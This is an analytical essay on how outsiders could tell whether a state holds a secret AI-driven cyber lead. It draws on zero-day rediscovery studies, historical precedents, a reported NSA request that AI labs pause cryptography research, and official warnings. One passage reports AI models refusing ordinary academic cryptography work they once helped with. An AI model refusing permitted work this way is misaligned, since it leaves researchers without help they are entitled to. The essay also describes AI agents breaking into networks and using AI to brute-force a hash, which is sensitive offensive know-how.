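An outsider may independently find a flaw that a state is keeping secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.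 The median time to write an exploit was 22 days, so a few weeks of work could produce an exploit that remained usable for years.

*Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris of Harvard, found more rediscovery. It examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were found by at least one other party within a year.

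RAND compared a private collection with public disclosures, so it could not count flaws that another group had also found but kept secret. The Harvard researchers looked for repeated discoveries in software that many people were searching at the same time, often for rewards. A state might expect a rediscovery rate closer to RAND's if the flaws it stockpiles are in obscure industrial equipment, and closer to Harvard's if they are in browsers.

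If the rate stays constant and every rediscovery leads to a patch, a stockpile of 100 flaws shrinks as follows.

| Flaws that others find each year | Left after one year | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94 | 84 |
| 15% (Harvard, low estimate) | 85 | 61 |
| 20% (Harvard, high estimate) | 80 | 51 |
| 50% (invented, for comparison) | 50 | 13 |

### Does AI make rediscovery more common?

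AI makes flaws easier to find, but it also brings more flaws within reach. Others will rediscover the flaws a state is keeping secret more often only if the number they find grows faster than the number that can be found. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that people can find, a state secretly knows of 50, and everyone else finds 60 a year at random. About three of those 60 will be flaws the state knows. If AI lets the others find 600 a year, they will find about 30 of the state's 50. But if AI also raises the number of findable flaws to 10,000, those 600 will again include only about three that the state knows.

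Real searches are not random, and people who use the same model are likely to find the same flaws. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on a Linux flaw he had already found by hand. The model found it in 8 of 100 attempts. At that rate, 28 attempts would have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. However, Heelan had picked out the relevant code, and the rate fell to 1 in 100 when the model had to read about four times as much. Those longer attempts also turned up a flaw that was new to Heelan, so the experiment is evidence both of rediscovery and of a larger supply of flaws to find.

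Two months later, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, that only attackers had known about. A state with a stockpile of such flaws would fear discoveries like this. But Google's analysts already had signs that an attack was coming and used them to direct the search, so the discovery was not fully independent.

In the most prominent case of 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement of 5 December that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say that they found the same weaknesses. If they did, two teams with models of similar strength discovered the same secret within months of each other, and a third might too.

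Counts of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, but they don't show how often different people find the same flaw, because the CVE list is meant to give each flaw only one entry. Software makers can measure this better from the duplicate reports they receive. A rising share of duplicates would suggest that secret stockpiles were also shrinking faster.

A state with the best model could stockpile flaws that public models cannot yet find. Those flaws would be fairly safe from discovery until others had a comparable model. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones suggests that this could take only months. Many of the flaws might then become findable at about the same time.

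Faster rediscovery would also weaken the case for hoarding exploits. Suppose an exploit would be worth ten times as much in a war three years from now as it is for spying today, and the war is certain. At RAND's rate of loss, keeping the exploit is worth 8.4 times as much as using it now. If others find 60% of such flaws each year, keeping it is worth only 0.64 times as much, so the state should spy with it now. If the chance of war is only one in ten, the state should use it now even at RAND's rate.

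### Repairs that come before the news

A state that knows about a flaw will want to protect itself, and repairs can be easier to see than attacks. In the 1970s the NSA reviewed the design of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM had developed for the US government. The cipher relied on tables of numbers that outsiders could not explain, and some critics suspected the NSA had used them to hide a weakness.

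In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and found that the Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the technique in 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The lead lasted about 16 years, and for most of that time the evidence of it was in the published standard. Many observers missed it because they thought changes that strengthened the cipher had been made to weaken it.

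EternalBlue left a similar trace. Microsoft usually names whoever reports a flaw, but it named no one when it patched the flaw EternalBlue used in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The NSA had reportedly warned the company after learning that the exploit had been stolen. But people who report flaws sometimes prefer to stay anonymous, so a missing name is weak evidence when nothing else is unusual.

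Outside observers can see some repairs. A public web server has to reveal to each visitor which kinds of encryption it supports, so anyone who records this information can see when a government changes it. Observers can't check classified networks this way. If a state's public servers all dropped one encryption method within a week, and no other country's did, it would be reasonable to ask what the state knew about that method.

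On 2 December 2026, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new purchases for those systems already had to meet the requirement from 1 January. An earlier executive order had also moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Without an explanation from the government, an outsider could have attributed the advisory to these deadlines.

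In this case the government gave a reason for urgency. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the advisory came after AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography in use. The advisory was still easy to connect to the wrong discovery. Otto linked it to papers that Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Three days later the companies wrote that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to those papers. The papers were also an odd reason for haste, since doubts about the new standards would hardly make people adopt them sooner.

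Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Because both companies had seen the weaknesses, their decision is better evidence of how serious the weaknesses are than a general call to upgrade. It does not show that anyone can already exploit them, and a company that sells security to its customers also has commercial reasons to move early.

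### When a rival's exploits stop working

If a state used AI to find and fix the flaws in its own networks, its rivals would notice that their exploits had stopped working. Suppose a rival holds ten unrelated exploits, and each has a 5.7% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that three or more fail in the same calendar month during that year is about one in 6,000. If that happened, the rival would have good reason to look for a common cause.

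That cause could be harmless. One update can change code that several exploits rely on, and new hardware can block a whole class of attacks, as Apple intended with the memory protection it added to iPhones in 2025. The defenders may also have caught the rival once and then recognised its other tools.

If a rival's exploits stopped working everywhere, a public patch or a leak would be a likely explanation. If they failed against one state's ministries and power companies but still worked on the same software elsewhere, that state had probably fixed the flaws without sharing the fixes. The rival could see this pattern, but the public would normally learn of it only through a defector, a leak or a decision to publish.

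### What Georgy Flyorov noticed in the library

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. In early 1942, as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he visited the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response. American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and the field's leading researchers were not publishing on other subjects either.

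Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because it might lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. He was right about the secrecy. Physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, mainly because they feared helping Germany, and an American committee was screening submissions by the middle of the year.

The silence was a leading indicator. Flyorov noticed it nearly two years after it began, but still more than three years before the first atomic bomb exploded. Moscow also had a warning from its spies, who had obtained British documents about a bomb by the autumn of 1941. Historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter influenced Stalin.

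The absence of fission papers in 1942 could have had an innocent explanation, because the war had disrupted the post and moved many physicists to radar and other projects. It was still informative because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. If a field averages four papers a month, published at random times, an empty month happens by chance only about 2% of the time. An empty quarter means very little for a laboratory that averages one paper every three months, because it happens by chance 37% of the time.

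### The pause in cryptography research

The closest parallel in 2026 began in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the US government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

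On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Sources told Reuters that Google had also paused, in November, and that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

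An analyst checking journals for missing research, as Flyorov did, would have struggled to notice this pause. Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK in July, and it released four papers on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, about two months into its reported pause. AI companies also hadn't been publishing such work long enough to establish a normal rate for comparison.

People gave the secret away instead. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly holding back at least one major result. Schock (2026), in *KI-Labore halten laut Aaronson Krypto-Durchbrüche zurück*, notes that Aaronson cited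 several reliable sources but gave no details. That weekend, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Cryptography researchers form new group* that researchers were organising too, though rumours alone could have prompted them to do so.

AI may have made it easier to decode a government's vague hints about a secret capability. The title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper was confidential, but Charles Hoskinson, a cryptographer whom the company had briefed, posted a hash of it so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. Little was lost, because the paper came out soon afterwards.

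The reported request could mean that the United States wanted to keep a usable break for itself. According to the Times, the NSA had also spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and had guarded the results closely. Reuters' sources said it was considering a rule that would let it see any significant finding first, which would be an advantage over other countries if the companies complied.

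But the NSA's public behaviour fits that explanation badly. The NSA urged everyone to replace the affected cryptography, which will eventually make the weaknesses useless, whereas Britain did not advise Germany to replace Enigma. VandeHei reports a defensive motive, the fear among intelligence officials that China might steal the research. An agency could have both motives, because replacing encryption takes years and it could exploit the old systems in the meantime. The companies are keeping their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how long the NSA has known about the weaknesses.

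It is also unclear whether a pause could protect a lead for long. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz expects Chinese developers to take about a year to make similar discoveries. Mowshowitz adds that during a pause Americans would not know which systems were about to fail. If so, a pause that hides a country's capabilities from rivals can also keep the country from seeing its own weaknesses.

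A long lull in published cryptography research will be harder to interpret from now on. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models have begun to refuse ordinary academic work in cryptography that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Published research may therefore fall even if no government is hiding anything. Suppose a long lull is 60% likely if a state is concealing a major cryptographic break and 5% likely if not. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and a lull raises a 5% probability of concealment to about 39%. If refusals make a lull 50% likely even without concealment, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability rises only to about 6%.

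## Do the signs reported by late 2026 show that any state has opened a gap?

By December 2026, American, British and Chinese officials had all warned that AI was changing cyber conflict. Some commentators thought one state was ahead, while others described a growing danger to everyone. Nobody behind the best-known warnings claimed that AI had already given one state a decisive lead.

### China's footholds in American infrastructure

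The boldest claim has little to do with AI. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China has spent a decade breaking into American water, energy, telecommunications and transport networks, and keeps dormant access there to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. It also argues that the United States lacks the defences and the credible deterrent to change this, which leaves a "widening asymmetry" in China's favour.

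If China could stop the United States from moving its forces on time, the asymmetry would be close to a decisive cyber gap. But Ferren and colleagues believe the United States leads in AI, though "only by months", and the best-known evidence for the asymmetry is older than today's AI agents. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) dates China's coming of age as a cyber threat to May 2023, when American agencies warned about the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon. The agencies later found that the group had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, largely by using tools already installed on its victims' computers.

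Judging an asymmetry also requires evidence about both sides, and American operations are mostly secret. In May 2026 President Trump, describing a conversation with China's leader, Xi Jinping, told reporters, "We do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China* quotes the remark. A president might well say this whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were. The leaked NSA tools are better evidence that the United States can get into foreign networks.

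Ferren and colleagues claim parity in attack, writing that China's hacking apparatus "rivals" the American one. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar claim in April when he called China a "peer competitor in cyberspace", according to SC Media's *China emerges as ‘peer competitor in cyberspace,’ UK NCSC head warns* (2026). If the two countries are equal in attack, the asymmetry would come mainly from weak American defences, which also help other attackers.

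Iran is the best example of a state other than China that appears able to disrupt Western infrastructure, even though it has no frontier model of its own. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren 2026) recounts that in July at least 12 American states reported attacks on the controllers that run water and wastewater systems. Some operators lost control of their equipment, and water pressure dropped. In August, Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days. China's access is probably much wider and quieter, and Ferren thinks the Iranian attacks don't show the full scope of the threat.

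China's footholds could still be decisive in a war over Taiwan. Whether they would be depends on how many would work when China tried to use them, how quickly Americans could restore service, and what the United States could do to China in return, none of which is public.

### Months, not years

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued the most urgent of the official warnings on 22 June 2026. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the agencies' heads wrote that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They pointed to the shrinking time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They did not name any state or claim that anyone had a lead.

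The agencies advised patching faster, replacing outdated systems, limiting access and rehearsing for breaches, and acknowledged that none of this was new. These measures are worth taking even if a decisive gap is very unlikely, so the urgent tone is little evidence of how probable the agencies thought one was.

Half of the forecast had come true within six months. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network in every completed run, and the NCSC responded with a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. No matching rise in attacks had appeared by early November.

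### Britain's forecast to 2028

The NCSC's judgements deserve more weight than most because the agency can combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, as it did in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the threat to 2028. The agency also defines "highly likely" as a probability of roughly 80 to 90% and "unlikely" as 25 to 35%.

Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the main judgements that the NCSC published on 3 November. The agency thinks it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. Groups linked to China and Russia were already using AI agents in 2026, so the second forecast is not evidence that either country has an advantage.

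The agency also judged that China was the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that it was highly likely to intend to. This comparison probably covers only states hostile to Britain, since a British list of threats has no reason to include the United States. China could therefore rank first on it and still be behind the United States.

The agency's own incident figures show no surge. It rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to 31 August 2026. Its previous review counted 204, or about four a week, and SC Media was still reporting that rate in April. A fall this steep may partly reflect a change in how the agency classifies incidents. Most successful attacks used familiar methods, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. But the year ended just as attackers were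 starting to use ARTEX, and the figures don't cover the autumn.

The NCSC's forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate so far. In 2025 it judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that forecast may hold only narrowly. The agents that attacked Taiwan in July 2026 needed little human help, but they exploited ordinary weaknesses, and in December the FBI was still reporting that people chose ARTEX's targets.

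### Does AI favour defenders?

The NCSC is fairly optimistic about the long run. It thinks the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" but warns, in words Martin quotes, that this "is not a given".

Dave Chismon, one of the agency's senior technologists, had been more pessimistic six weeks earlier. He argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers have more freedom because they lose little if an agent crashes the server it is breaking into, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could lose the use of its scanners. The two views are compatible if attackers benefit now and defenders catch up once they trust their tools.

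Neither view establishes which state is ahead. Segal argues that, as Chinese models approach American ones, the advantage will go to the country that applies AI to defence faster. A June article from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that restrictions on Anthropic's models could waste a "fleeting opportunity to harden U.S. networks", since adversaries would eventually get comparable tools anyway.

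### How the contest looks from Beijing

In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, described American AI in much the same terms that Western officials use for Chinese hackers. The ministry is behind many of the hacking campaigns that worry Washington. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find many flaws quickly, link them into attack paths and complete complex hacking tasks.

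Chen's evidence was the existence of capable American models, which is an input sign. It amounts to claiming that others have a dangerous capability, without saying that China lacks it. Chen also wrote that AI was drastically lowering the barriers to attack, which fits diffusion better than an American monopoly.

Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The ministry has publicly accused the United States of hacking before, as in October 2025, when it said the NSA had hacked China's national time service. Chen's silence is therefore mild evidence that the ministry had not identified a major American attack run by AI, though it may have found one and preferred not to reveal what it could detect.

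The article did not cover China's own operations. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, possibly with AI support. If genuine, the documents are an input sign for China, though armed forces everywhere rehearse attacks.

Chinese commentators also responded to the British warning by accusing the West. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy as saying that Western countries are the ones that have "spared no effort" to weaponise AI. The article cites the Financial Times report on the NSA's use of Mythos in support.

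### Kang Lee on attackers who leave fewer traces

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, worries less about who has the better model than about who can see the attacker. Because the makers of Chinese models do not report misuse, outsiders learn only what they can find in the victims' networks. Lee cites the attack on Taiwan, in which investigators could not determine which model the agents had used.

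This argument, that the danger is rising and the evidence is getting poorer, does not depend on China being ahead. It implies that AI companies' misuse reports are a bad way to compare states. If Chinese groups moved from American models to Chinese ones, Anthropic would report fewer Chinese cases even if Chinese activity grew. The NSA's work with Mythos would not appear in such a report because the NSA is an authorised customer.

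Defenders can still see Chinese groups' attacks, however. TeamT5 saw them more than double after the groups adopted open models, which is one of the clearest signs that AI has increased a state's activity. But this is weak evidence of a lead, because the models were free to everyone.

### Analysts who doubt that AI has changed the balance

A lead of a few months in AI models seems to matter more for hacking than for aircraft and ships, because hackers can start using new models quickly. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos within two weeks of its announcement, and Storm-0940 was using ARTEX within about two months of its release. Some analysts think such a lead hardly matters. One writer for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the American lead "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces take years to put new technology to use. That argument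 is persuasive for aircraft and ships, and even in hacking it still takes years to build up target knowledge, secure access and a trained command that can turn intrusions into military effects.

According to a Council on Foreign Relations article on the Trump administration's cyber strategy, AI is no "silver bullet" for American hackers, because it also helps defenders and China is investing heavily in the same tools. The writer describes American disruption of Chinese campaigns as an endless cycle of temporary takedowns. If so, better AI might let each side disrupt the other more often without leaving either one ahead.

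The British evidence supports a more modest version of these doubts. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Horne attributed the coming danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now exploit at scale, and said AI had not created new ways to attack. Such an advantage lasts only as long as the weaknesses do, which could be many years in Britain's old industrial equipment.

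### Why each side points at the other

Two equally capable states could each believe that the other is the aggressor. Suppose each carries out 100 operations against the other and detects 20 of those aimed at itself. Each publicises the 20 it detected and keeps quiet about its own 100. A reader in either country then learns of 20 hostile operations and none by their own side. Senior officials also know about their own side's operations, but they can't discuss them in public, and they may know far less about what the other side has suffered or noticed.

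Officials also have good reasons to err on the side of warning, because a cyber chief who fails to warn of a real attack may never be forgiven, while few people remember an unnecessary call to patch.

Warnings can also help their sources win funding or policy changes. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC coupled its November forecast with a call for "urgent investment in resilience", and it had new programmes to run. Chen's article criticised foreign export controls and closed models, which China wants weakened. Antiy sells security products. These interests weaken the warnings as evidence, as the U.S. Air Force's interests did in the 1950s, but they do not show that anyone was exaggerating, because an official who believes in a threat will also ask for money to meet it.

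However, the British and American agencies may have secret evidence of Chinese capabilities that no company has reported, and Chen's ministry may have similar evidence of American ones. A private observer should give this possibility only limited weight. When an agency with access to classified intelligence forecasts routine AI use by 2028 and never mentions a decisive lead, it has probably either found none or found one that it is unwilling to disclose.

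### An American lead, a Chinese lead or diffusion?

These explanations can overlap, since one state could be ahead while everyone improves. They still predict different things.

| Explanation | What should have appeared by late 2026 | What outsiders saw | What would stay hidden anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive American lead | Early, exclusive access to the best models; well-defended Chinese targets falling in unusual numbers; hardened American networks | NSA use of Mythos and secret findings in cryptography; no reported AI-run attack on China; breaches of US agencies | Most American operations, and any Chinese losses that Beijing conceals |
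| Decisive Chinese lead | Quiet access to well-defended targets on a scale no other state could match; American exploits failing in China | Old footholds in US infrastructure; noisy attacks with ARTEX; public models months behind | Dormant access, unreleased models, repairs to Chinese networks |
| Diffusion without a decisive lead | Several states and many criminals gaining similar abilities within months; more attacks overall | Chinese, Russian, North Korean and criminal use of AI agents; more exploited flaws, but no matching rise in serious incidents | Intrusions that victims never notice or never report |

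The case for an American lead rests almost entirely on input signs. American laboratories had the best models, and the NSA had early access to at least one of them. But the American advantage in cyber work was narrow. In June, security researchers said that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match the latest American ones at finding security bugs, though not at other tasks, according to OODA Loop. The AI Security Institute's tests showed a lag of several months. The breaches at American agencies weaken the case more. If hackers with a free tool can get into an FBI database, the United States has not hardened its networks, and a rival that can hit back may be able to offset even a large American lead in attack.

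China's operations are highly visible and some of its access is old and deep, but there is little sign that AI gave it an exclusive advantage. Chinese hackers used tools that North Koreans and criminals were also using within months. The most worrying possibility is that China has used AI to multiply the quiet footholds that Ferren and colleagues describe. Until someone found them, outside observers could not tell whether they existed.

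Diffusion fits the public record best, but if powerful tools had spread widely, one would expect many more damaging attacks than British officials had seen by November. The tools may have been too new to have had much effect, or their users may have broken mostly into places they could already have entered by older methods. Victims may also not have noticed some attacks yet. The first two possibilities would mean that AI had changed the contest less than the model tests suggest, for states as well as criminals.

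Illustrative numbers show how far this evidence should move an opinion. Suppose an observer starts with a 5% probability of a decisive American gap, 5% for a Chinese one and 90% for diffusion without either. By December, no state's known operations stood far above everyone else's. The observer might judge this 40% likely under an American gap, because outsiders see few American operations; 20% likely under a Chinese gap, because Western companies watch Chinese groups closely; and 80% likely under diffusion. The observer might also judge the reports of American access to special models and cryptographic findings 60% likely under an American gap and 30% likely otherwise.

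If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of an American gap ends at about 5%, almost where it began. The probability of a Chinese gap falls to about 1%, and the probability of diffusion rises to about 94%.

The result depends heavily on how well each state could hide a lead. If a decisive American lead would leave the visible record looking as ordinary as diffusion does, its probability would rise to about 10%. If a Chinese lead consisted mainly of dormant access, making an ordinary-looking record 50% likely instead of 20%, its probability would be about 3%.
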